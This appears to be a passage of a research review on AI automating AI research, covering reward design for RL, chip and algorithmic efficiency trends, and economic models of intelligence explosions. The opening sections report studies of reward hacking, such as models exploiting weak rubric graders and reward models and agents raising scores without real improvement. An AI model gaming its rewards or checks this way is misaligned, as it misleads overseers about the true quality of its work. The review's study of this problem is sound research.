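A model may be more reliable at finding a specific error than at certifying that a whole answer is correct. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) builds on this difference by treating a detected error as evidence against a solution, but not treating the absence of detected errors as proof that the solution is right. The model can still reject valid work. A human rater could use such a model too, since checking one alleged mistake in a long proof takes less time than searching the whole proof. Scarce experts could then check more work, but a solution with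 an error that both the model and the rater miss would still be rewarded.

Another approach is to divide quality into separate criteria. An expert writes a list of criteria, called a rubric, for each task, and a model decides which ones an answer meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how reliable this grading remains during training. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on medical and science questions, using either a cheap, weak grader or a stronger one. At regular intervals, they took the criteria for which the grader had newly given credit and counted how often three leading models from different companies all disagreed with the grader.

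| Share of new credit that all three models rejected | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In about a third of the wrongly credited cases, the criterion required two things and the grader accepted an answer with only one. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader lost a quarter of its gains as training continued, while the model trained with the strong grader kept improving.

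A strong grader could not make up for gaps in the rubric. Judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric, but preferred the answers from before the training when they rated each answer as a whole. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The judges were also AI systems, so their ratings don't directly measure human opinion. A research plan could have the same fault if it listed a control experiment and every relevant risk but addressed a pointless question.

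Revising the rubric during training only partly solves the problem. *RubricArmor* (2026) notes that these revisions respond to behaviour the model has already shown, and instead tries to find the loopholes before training starts.

### Rewards from automatic checks

Some tasks can be scored without a person or another model judging the answers. For R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1, DeepSeek took a pre-trained model and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic. A program scored the model by comparing its final answers with known solutions or running its code against tests. A second reward, for format only, trained the model to put its reasoning and its answer in the right places. DeepSeek skipped training on demonstrations, and it avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale training.

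The model made 16 attempts at each question. The training algorithm subtracted the average reward of the 16 from each attempt's reward, then divided the result by their standard deviation. If four attempts were correct and earned 1 while the others earned 0, the average would be 0.25. Each correct attempt would get about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training would make the reasoning behind the correct attempts more likely. If all 16 succeeded or all failed, the rewards would be identical and there would be no difference to learn from.

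During training, R1-Zero's success rate on AIME, a demanding mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches without being shown how. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that hard questions, a reliable check and enough compute matter more for reasoning than large-scale human annotation. The evidence is strong for mathematics, but R1-Zero started from a very large model already pre-trained on plenty of mathematics and code.

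*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says this kind of training is possible for proofs, programs with tests, factual questions and games. *What Broke & Why* (2026) rates exact mathematical answers and program tests as relatively safe rewards, but warns that models can exploit automatic scores for searching or using websites, because the scores capture only part of the goal. Even a program that passes all its tests may contain a bug. An agent rewarded for raising an experiment's score might likewise raise it without improving the method.

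People also have to prepare the checks. *UI-Mate* (2026) says it is expensive to write tasks by hand for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the instruction, the starting conditions and the test for completion all have to match. It generates the tasks automatically instead. Each test must return 0 in the starting state and 1 in a known finished state, and a further stage looks for tests that satisfy this rule but misrepresent the instruction.

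### How much human feedback remains

R1's training gives an idea of how developers combine the different rewards. After a small set of demonstrations, the model went through a stage of reinforcement learning with automatic checks, then more imitation, then a second stage of reinforcement learning. Only the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps, or 24%, included preference rewards, and even there automatic checks continued alongside them. The test results before and after each stage look quite different:

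| Test | First stage: automatic checks | Second stage: checks and preferences |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics), % correct | 59.0 → 74.0 | 78.1 → 79.8 |
| Codeforces (programming), rating | 1534 → 1687 | 1746 → 2029 |
| AlpacaEval (preferred answers), % | 50.1 → 55.8 | 62.1 → 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (preferred answers), % | 73.2, down from 77.0 | 75.6 → 92.3 |

The preference rewards seem to have mattered most for how much judges liked the answers. The programming rating also rose in the second stage, but the automatic checks continued during that stage and could explain the rise. Part of the ArenaHard gain may have come from fitting the model to that benchmark, because DeepSeek-V3 had compared the training pairs using ArenaHard's prompt format.

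DeepSeek-V3 made the comparisons behind the helpfulness reward, so the share of training steps that used direct human comparisons for helpfulness was close to zero. People still shaped the questions and the examples. For tasks without a reliable reward, DeepSeek used human annotation to produce examples for imitation and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. The 24% is not an estimate for the leading models of 2026, because R1 is a single model from early 2025 and a share of training steps is a poor measure of influence.

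### Teaching research judgement

Research on training models without fully automatic checks has grown quickly. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), Dash, Clavier and colleagues broke instructions into checklists and had a model grade each item. To see whether the grades were a reliable training signal, they tested the model trained on them on IFEval, a benchmark that uses fixed rules to check whether an answer follows instructions. Its score rose by up to 11.1 points. They caution that giving partial credit can reward incomplete answers. The result shows that training on an imperfect judge's grades can improve a model, but it is much easier to establish whether an answer follows instructions than whether an experiment was worth running.

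Meta's researchers applied the checklist idea to research plans. They automatically extracted goals and rubrics from published papers and trained a model to write a plan for each goal. A frozen copy of the original model graded each plan against the rubric, which the model in training could not see. Human experts assessed the method on machine-learning goals in a 225-hour study. The method draws on expert knowledge in published papers without requiring new ratings, but a rubric taken from one successful paper may penalise a good plan that takes a different approach.

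Other groups train models on how earlier research was received. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a judge trained to predict which of two papers had more citations. The judge then serves as the reward model for a second model that proposes research ideas. Citations are plentiful and come from experts, but they take years to accumulate. They also reflect fashion as well as quality, so a model trained this way might learn to propose fashionable work.

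Experimental results are a better guide, but reinforcement learning tries so many proposals that running them all would take too much compute. The method in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) is therefore to run some experiments, give the records to a language model, and have it predict how much each new proposal would improve the results. Each reward then takes one model call instead of a whole training run. But the predictor is itself a reward model, and the proposals that score highest may be the ones whose benefits it overestimates. Running a sample of the highest-scoring proposals would reveal such errors but use more compute.

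*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that the first attempts to train a model for this task using reinforcement learning alone produced consistent reward hacking and incomplete reasoning. The researchers had to train the model on examples of scientific argument first.

Judgement seems to be at least partly trainable. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will work. But choosing between two ideas is easier than coming up with a good one, and records of past experiments may be a poor guide to a new kind of model. Chan and colleagues think the key question about data as a limit on AI progress is how widely training with fast, checkable feedback generalises.

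## Historical measurements of progress in chips and algorithms

If AI learns to do useful research on chips and algorithms, chips should eventually provide more computation per dollar or watt, or algorithms should need less computation to reach a given level of performance. Both were already improving quickly when people did nearly all the research, so anyone looking for a speed-up needs to compare new rates of progress with the historical ones.

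### Chips and training runs

Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* covers the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. Epoch divides the chips' total peak computing power by their total price in constant 2025 dollars, so widely sold chips count for more. It multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the numbers the chip processes, so doing twice as many operations at half the precision does not count as an improvement. By this measure, performance per dollar rose by 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years.

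Growth ran at about 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then at roughly 100% a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the previous generation. Three years of data with one big change of generation don't establish a long-run rate. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts the pace since the early 2010s at a doubling every 2.5 years, or about 32% a year. Developers also gained speed by using less precise numbers, going from 32 bits to 8 or 4, but there is little room to go lower.

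Peak arithmetic speed is only a rough guide to how much useful work a computer can do, because memory and the links between chips also limit it. A November 2026 analysis on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page found that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. A company that wants to run thousands of AI researchers may care more about the capacity to run agents.

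Leading chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, a doubling every two years, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which compares chips at the same 16-bit precision. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports a 34% yearly improvement for whole supercomputers, almost all of it from better chips. Even so, the power needs of the leading supercomputers doubled every year, and by March 2025 the most powerful, xAI's Colossus, required about 300 megawatts.

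Training compute has grown much faster than chip efficiency. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020 because developers used more chips, trained for longer and bought better chips. Cunningham and colleagues warn that data on training compute since 2024 are scarce, so the recent part of this trend is less certain. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by only about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The compute used in the largest training runs can grow faster than this supply only for a while, if the runs last longer or use a larger share of the chips.

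### A worked year

Suppose a company spends $100 million on its largest training run one year. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, by Epoch AI's figures, so the next year it spends $350 million. Each dollar also buys 1.49 times as much computation as it did the year before, so training compute grows about 5.2-fold (3.5 × 1.49), close to the fivefold trend. If algorithmic efficiency also triples, effective compute grows about 16-fold (5.2 × 3).

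The result depends heavily on the figure for algorithms. Because the factors multiply, the shares below divide up the logarithm of the total growth:

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Growth in effective compute | Share from higher spending | Share from better chips and algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 times | 53% | 47% |
| 3 times | 16 times | 46% | 54% |
| 10 times | 52 times | 32% | 68% |

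AI that speeds up research can directly raise only the chip and algorithm factors. If investors stopped increasing their spending, effective compute in the middle case would grow by a factor of 4.5 a year instead of 16, so research would have to become much faster to maintain the old pace.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers can estimate algorithmic progress by choosing a level of performance, finding models that reached it at different dates, and calculating how quickly the compute they needed fell. Few models have known training compute, so the estimates can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or 244 million, in a year.

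The alternative is to fit a statistical model that relates performance to compute and date. This uses more of the data but depends on assumptions about how the three are related. The best-known estimate of this kind is from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, and fitted scaling laws that allowed for algorithms improving over time. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 22 months. This is equivalent to a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency per year, with an interval of 1.5 to 64.

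Anson Ho, who led the study, reassessed it in a 2026 review for Epoch AI's newsletter. His model had assumed that every developer's software was equally good at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill had pointed out that this could bias the result in either direction, and that actual growth might be up to nine times slower. The review also covers three estimates from 2025, by Scher, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and by another group led by Ho:

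| Estimate | Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Mainly a statistical model | 3 times | 1.5–64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Statistical model | 3 times | 2–40 |
| Ho's 2025 group, main method | Statistical model | 6 times | 2–50 |
| Scher | Models matched by performance | 16 times (median) | 2–200, around a best guess of 20 |

Ho's own best guess, including improvements made after pre-training, is a gain of 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The estimates agree that progress is rapid, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they all rely on published models and on test scores that developers may have tuned for. Ho gets a lower estimate, 2 to 5 times a year, from a simpler comparison. OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on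 MMLU, an exam-style benchmark.

### The cost of repeating GPT-2

Researchers can also track progress by training an old model again with new methods. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year. The footnote giving this figure doesn't mention the hardware. Training time measures compute only if the hardware stays the same, so some of the gain may come from better chips.

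Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had trained a model slightly better than GPT-2 for about $73, roughly 600 times less than the original's cost of about $43,000. The original run used 32 of Google's chips for a week (5,376 chip-hours), and Karpathy's used eight Nvidia H100s for three hours (24 chip-hours), a 220-fold reduction. If an H100 is about eight times as fast as the older chip, the number of operations fell only about 30-fold, or by a factor of 1.6 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical forum post by a self-described non-expert, attributes even less to improvements in learning algorithms, counting the Transformer itself plus perhaps a factor of 10 since 2018.

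Fixing the hardware solves this problem. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* describes the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a set loss on eight H100s in the shortest time. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record time improved about 15-fold in some eight months, then fell further when observers thought the gains had run out. This is far faster than 1.6 times a year, but contestants can tune everything for one target on one machine, and a faster time may come from code that uses the chips better as well as from fewer operations. The contest shows how much a crowd can gain when every idea takes minutes to test, but not whether the ideas would work on a model thousands of times larger.

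### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had produced the historical gains. They started with a small modern Transformer, undid one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements, such as a different activation function or a newer way of representing word order, reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

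The gains also overlapped. Moving from an LSTM, a type of network that predates the Transformer, to a modern Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, while multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Even after Gundlach and colleagues added published estimates for better data and other improvements they had not tested, the total gain was only about 76-fold. Ho and colleagues' rate implies a gain of about 22,000-fold over the decade, nearly 300 times as much.

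Such small models could have missed gains that grow with scale, so Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters to 20 or 29 million. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, while a Transformer can refer directly to any earlier token in its input. They fitted the same formula to the best results of each type:

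L = 1.9 + A/C^a

L is the loss, C the training compute, and 1.9 the loss that no model can remove. The constant A sets the height of the curve, and the exponent a sets how quickly it falls. For the Transformer, A was 86.2 and a was 0.093, while for the LSTM they were 39.7 and 0.067. Ten times the compute removes about 19% of the Transformer's reducible loss and 14% of the LSTM's. By these curves, each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the factor by which switching to a Transformer would reduce the compute needed to reach the same loss.

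In the experiments, the saving rose from 7.9-fold at an easy performance level to 29-fold at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, and estimated a 352-fold saving. This estimate assumes that developers sized their Transformers as Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020.

The later switch to Chinchilla's balance of model size and data also brought larger gains at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues estimated these gains without training new models, using the Chinchilla formula to predict the loss of a model sized by Kaplan's rule and then calculating how much less compute a better-balanced model would need for the same loss. The two rules perform about equally well near the sizes Kaplan's group had tested, but by 2023 the switch reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. The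 calculation uses the original Chinchilla constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues had already corrected, and assumes developers followed each rule in turn.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 times | 72% |
| Chinchilla's rebalancing of size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other improvements counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
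| Total | 3,360 times | 100% |

The Transformer and the rebalancing together make up 88% of the reconstructed 3,360-fold gain. The total estimated gain is 22,000-fold, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. That gap could come from better data, many small inventions that nobody has counted, or errors in the extrapolation.

Those errors could be large. The final experiments took three days on eight chips, and the largest used roughly a ten-thousandth of the compute of the 2023 models. If the difference between the two values of a were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed to match the measured results at 10^16 operations. The Transformer and the rebalancing still accounted for most of the gain in every version. A better-tuned LSTM might also have scaled better, since researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and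 much less time on LSTMs. The experiments are good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, but the exact figure of 88% is much less certain.

A historical rate of algorithmic progress can include gains that came from buying more chips, which makes the usual multiplication of compute by algorithmic efficiency misleading. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers kept using one modern Transformer design and only increased its compute, its efficiency would appear to grow by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with a slightly simpler Transformer.

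### Does scaling help algorithms, or limit them?

These results suggest that scaling enables algorithmic progress. A new method may look unremarkable in a small test and show its advantage only in a large one, so a company with more compute can get more from known methods and has a better chance of recognising new ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a world that had never discovered the Transformer. With the compute of 2026, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers would almost certainly notice.

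If algorithms improve mainly because compute grows, their progress could stall when compute stops growing. Gundlach and colleagues warn that regulation or limits on energy or chip supply could slow algorithmic progress substantially. At 10^16 operations, where the LSTM and the Transformer differ much less, they estimate that algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in a decade. They put the ten-year gain from Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more transistors on a chip, at 32-fold. If algorithmic progress does depend on compute, a company could not sustain the feedback loop simply by replacing new chips with more AI researchers.

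Forethought suspects that Gundlach and colleagues understate the effect. They treated mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites estimates of 7-fold and 20-fold gains from two other studies, both growing with compute. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks may also need a large model to work well, but nobody has measured this as cleanly.

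Still, Forethought does not draw a simple forecast from this evidence. Slower past progress at constant compute is a reason to expect slower future progress. But if different methods become useful at each scale, those available at the next scale could be much better or worse than those found at earlier scales. Some evidence also weighs against a strict dependence on scale. In his review, Ho observes that capabilities had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explain this more easily.

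### How much of the progress came from data

"Algorithmic progress" usually means the improvement that remains after accounting for compute, so it includes better training text. Beren Millidge argued in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that this makes the name misleading. Developers once trained on barely filtered web pages, and now use text they have carefully selected or generated with other models. They also spend heavily on training data. According to Epoch AI's review, one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

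Some of the apparent efficiency gains come from how researchers count compute. When a large model generates training data for a small one, they usually count only the compute used to train the small model. This makes the small model look extremely efficient, although much of the computation took place in the large one.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports a direct test by Patel and Han. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published method for building and training a model and a public collection of text. They trained models on different combinations of method and text, with up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text had the same effect as using 12 times as much compute, while switching from the 2019 method to the 2025 method was equivalent to 3.7 times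 as much.

When Patel and Han changed both, the gain was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. Multiplying the separate gains of 12 and 3.7 would give 44 times, so the gains overlapped in compute terms, much as Gundlach and colleagues' did. The annual rate is close to the 1.6 calculated above from Karpathy's run, which fits the idea that progress at small scale has been slower than the estimates for leading models.

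The claim that most progress came from data is compatible with the Transformer being important. Patel and Han began with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so they could not measure the effect of switching from LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text, so they could not measure the effect of better data. Both experiments would fit a large gain from architecture before 2019, followed by gains mostly from data.

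Data may not matter as much in the largest models. Small models benefit from careful filtering because they have little capacity to waste, but Forethought cites research in which filtering eventually hurt as compute grew. Patel and Han also point out that many improvements to models made very large training runs possible, for example by keeping training stable. A test with small models doesn't measure this benefit. Most of their text collections also came from the same archive of web pages, and developers can only filter a fixed archive so many times.

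If better data did drive progress, a shortage of compute might be less of an obstacle to AI researchers. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt told Patel and Han that automated researchers could test many of these data improvements simply by training models on different selections of data and comparing the results. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) similarly concludes that limits on data would slow an AI-driven acceleration but not stop it. But a small training run can only identify data that help a small model, so testing data for large models would still require large training runs.

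### Why human history is a weak guide to AI researchers

The historical rates come from a period when people did most of the research and nearly all the inputs to it were growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If algorithmic efficiency triples while staff and experiment compute also triple, the totals alone aren't enough to determine how much staff and compute each contributed. Estimating the returns to research effort therefore requires further assumptions.

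AI researchers would change that mix, because a company could increase the number of copies much faster than the number of chips available for their experiments. The historical data contain no close precedent for this. The shortage of chips could slow the copies' research, but they might choose experiments better, learn more from small ones, or try thousands of minor ideas that people would not have had time to test.

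AI's effect also depends on what kind of work it can do. AI that could filter data and tune settings but not invent new designs would speed up what Patel and Han measured, but might add little to what Gundlach and colleagues consider most important. Their reconstruction contains only one change as large as the Transformer, and people found it. One case is very weak evidence of how often people will find another, and even weaker evidence of whether AI could.

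## Economic models of when acceleration sustains itself

Working out what happens when AI does the research requires a model. Most such models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology. Applied to AI, as Cunningham and colleagues apply it, the equation is:

dA/dt = k × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it rises, L is research labour and k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, but if λ is lower, the rate less than doubles because some of their work overlaps. The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas becoming harder to find. If β is above 0, the same team makes smaller percentage gains as A rises.

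Suppose that λ is 1, β is 0.71, and a team has just doubled efficiency in six months. Without new staff, the next doubling would take 9.8 months and the one after that 16 months. To keep doubling efficiency every six months, the team would have to grow by 64% each time. Cunningham and colleagues cite 2020 work by Nicholas Bloom and others that found the same pattern in fields from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research effort.

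### Feeding AI back as labour

If AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research labour, L, grows in proportion to efficiency, A. The larger workforce speeds up progress, but new ideas also become harder to find, which slows it down. Which effect is stronger depends on the returns to research effort, r, defined as the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In Jones's equation, r equals λ/β.

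If λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Starting from six months gives:

| Doubling | Fixed human team, r = 1.4 | AI does the research, r = 1.4 | AI, r = 1 | AI, r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 9.8 | 4.9 | 6 | 8.1 |
| Third | 16.1 | 4.0 | 6 | 10.9 |
| Fourth | 26.5 | 3.3 | 6 | 14.6 |
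| Fifth | 43.5 | 2.7 | 6 | 19.7 |

Progress keeps accelerating without outside help if r is above 1. If r is below 1, progress slows down but is still much faster than with a fixed human team. Taken literally, the second column fits infinitely many doublings into 33 months, but economists don't expect that because r has to fall as software approaches its physical limits. The model predicts acceleration only for as long as r stays above 1.

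Efficiency gains are easy to convert into research labour if they are used to run more copies of an AI. But a company can also use better training methods to make each copy more capable, and it is then harder to say how many ordinary researchers each copy is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to these gains, and call the assumption potentially questionable.

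Handing research over to AI could also cause a single large jump in speed, whatever the value of r. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day, so those chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power to run than today's models. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) notes that the first such systems might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, even 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

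### Estimates of r

When research labour grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows r times as fast. Researchers can therefore estimate r from history by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of the workforce. Forethought collected several estimates of this kind, most of them by Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 |
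| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

Computer vision has the best data, and even its 90% interval runs from 0.8 to 2.4. A later analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), which Chan and colleagues rely on, gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. Two of its three 90% intervals include values below 1, and the widest runs from 0.4 to 2.7.

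Chips appear to have much higher returns. Forethought cites an earlier estimate of about 7 for computer hardware and 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though it notes that both may be too high. These returns are consistent with the finding that chip research needs ever more effort, because each doubling of effort can still produce several doublings of performance even as ideas become harder to find. But the estimates measure effort by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people, so the return to labour alone would be lower.

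The estimates for software have a similar problem. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the authors who published in each field, but computing power was growing at the same time and probably contributed to the progress. If compute grew as fast as the number of authors and contributed half of the research input, the return to labour alone would be half the measured figure, and the central estimates would fall to between 0.6 and 0.95, all below the threshold. Training compute has grown faster than most workforces, which would lower the estimates further.

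Other errors could make the estimates too low. Most of the estimates leave out improvements made after pre-training. They also measure the cost of a given level of performance, which misses that a more capable researcher might do things that no number of weaker ones can. Author counts can bias the estimates in either direction, because fields borrow ideas from one another. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested Jones's equation on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates to which these calculations apply it. A central estimate of 1.4 does not show that r is safely above 1.

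### From r to a forecast

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used such estimates to simulate what would happen after full automation. In their scenario, AI replaces each researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies that think 30 times as fast, and the company's computing power then stays constant. They began with the figure for computer vision and adjusted it in steps:

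| Adjustment | Value of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements after pre-training | 4 |
| No growth in experiment compute | 3 |
| No new hardware scales with easy gains left to find | 1.7 |
| Ideas become harder to find by about 2030 | 1.2 |

The result is close to the starting point because large adjustments in opposite directions roughly cancel, and several of those adjustments are judgements based on little data. Davidson and Houlden therefore let r vary from 0.4 to 3.6, which puts it above 1 in about 58% of their simulations. They also assumed that automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8, and that software could become between a million and 10 quadrillion times more efficient before reaching its limits.

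They estimate a roughly 60% chance that AI makes more than three years' worth of overall progress, at recent rates, in under one year, and a 20% chance that it makes more than ten. They attribute half of recent progress to compute, so three years' worth of overall progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software progress.

The initial jump alone could produce almost the same results, without any further acceleration. In the forecast's assumed range, the jump is at least sixfold about 60% of the time, which is enough to fit three years of progress into one. It is at least twentyfold about 17% of the time, which is enough to fit ten years into one unless software reaches its limits first. The forecast is therefore mostly about how much faster progress would become, and is weak evidence on whether the speed-up would sustain itself. The estimated size of the jump is based partly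 on interviews and surveys, including one of only five researchers, whose estimates of the speed-up in overall progress ranged from 2 to 20 times.

How quickly progress accelerates also depends on λ. Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's results, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster in about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is surprising if researchers duplicate each other's work. Davidson and Houlden's median assumption is that doubling labour with compute fixed makes progress only 23% faster. With that assumption and the same r, the tenfold acceleration takes about six years.

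### Compute for experiments

A company with a fixed number of chips can't give every new copy of an AI its own experiments. Davidson and Houlden account for this by modelling research input as the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. If labour grows 100-fold and compute stays the same, research input grows tenfold. More labour always helps in this formula, but if every idea takes a fixed amount of compute to test, more labour stops helping once all the chips are in use.

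Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to find out which description is closer to the truth by looking at how AI companies' use of staff and compute changed with their relative prices. They found that labour can replace compute well enough for software progress to keep accelerating if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size, but not if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

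One reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Forethought argues that if a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. But companies would also use these algorithms to train stronger models. If experiments have to keep up with those models, they will take up as large a share of the chips as before, and the better algorithms won't help.

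A better reply is that large experiments may often be unnecessary. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers could also catch bugs before a run starts, stop a run as soon as its result is clear, and spend more time on methods such as prompting that need little compute. But the Transformer's advantage over older networks grew with scale, so small tests can miss some of the most important improvements.

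Even a known improvement may need more compute to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithmic efficiency. If compute is 100, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. They also give a reason to be optimistic about progress with fixed compute. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because companies kept paying for larger runs. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well at a fixed scale.

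An experiment could settle much of this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Because this would be expensive, they also suggest using AI labour in place of human labour, or asking managers how much they would gain from twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

The calculations so far assume that AI does all the research. If people still have to do 10% of the work, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to 10 times, however fast the AI is. The limit rises to 20 times when their share falls to 5%, and to 100 times when it falls to 1%. Progress could therefore keep accelerating before full automation, but only if AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks.

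Using a more general model, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) also found in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if tasks are automated fast enough. But as Chan and colleagues note, nobody has good data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would hold back the rest.

Adding more copies might not help with such tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises the standard model for implying that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading researcher. The paper proposes measuring the share of research tasks that AI can do separately from how much work it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Copies that need less compute increase only the work per unit of compute. If nothing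 raises the share of tasks that AI can do, the remaining tasks increasingly limit progress.

AI could also be good at improving only some parts of a system, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to cause temporary "growth spurts". For example, if training a model has two necessary stages that use 50 units of compute each, and AI can improve only the second, halving the compute for that stage reduces the total from 100 to 75. Further halvings reduce it to 62.5 and then 56.25, but never below 50. Some methods also have a natural limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in running finished models more efficiently, and less with designing new architectures.

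### Long training runs

A new model can't help with research until its long training run ends, but Forethought argues that a company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. After a 30-fold gain, for example, it could finish a run in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their simulation in which training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles. The main results changed by no more than about two percentage points.

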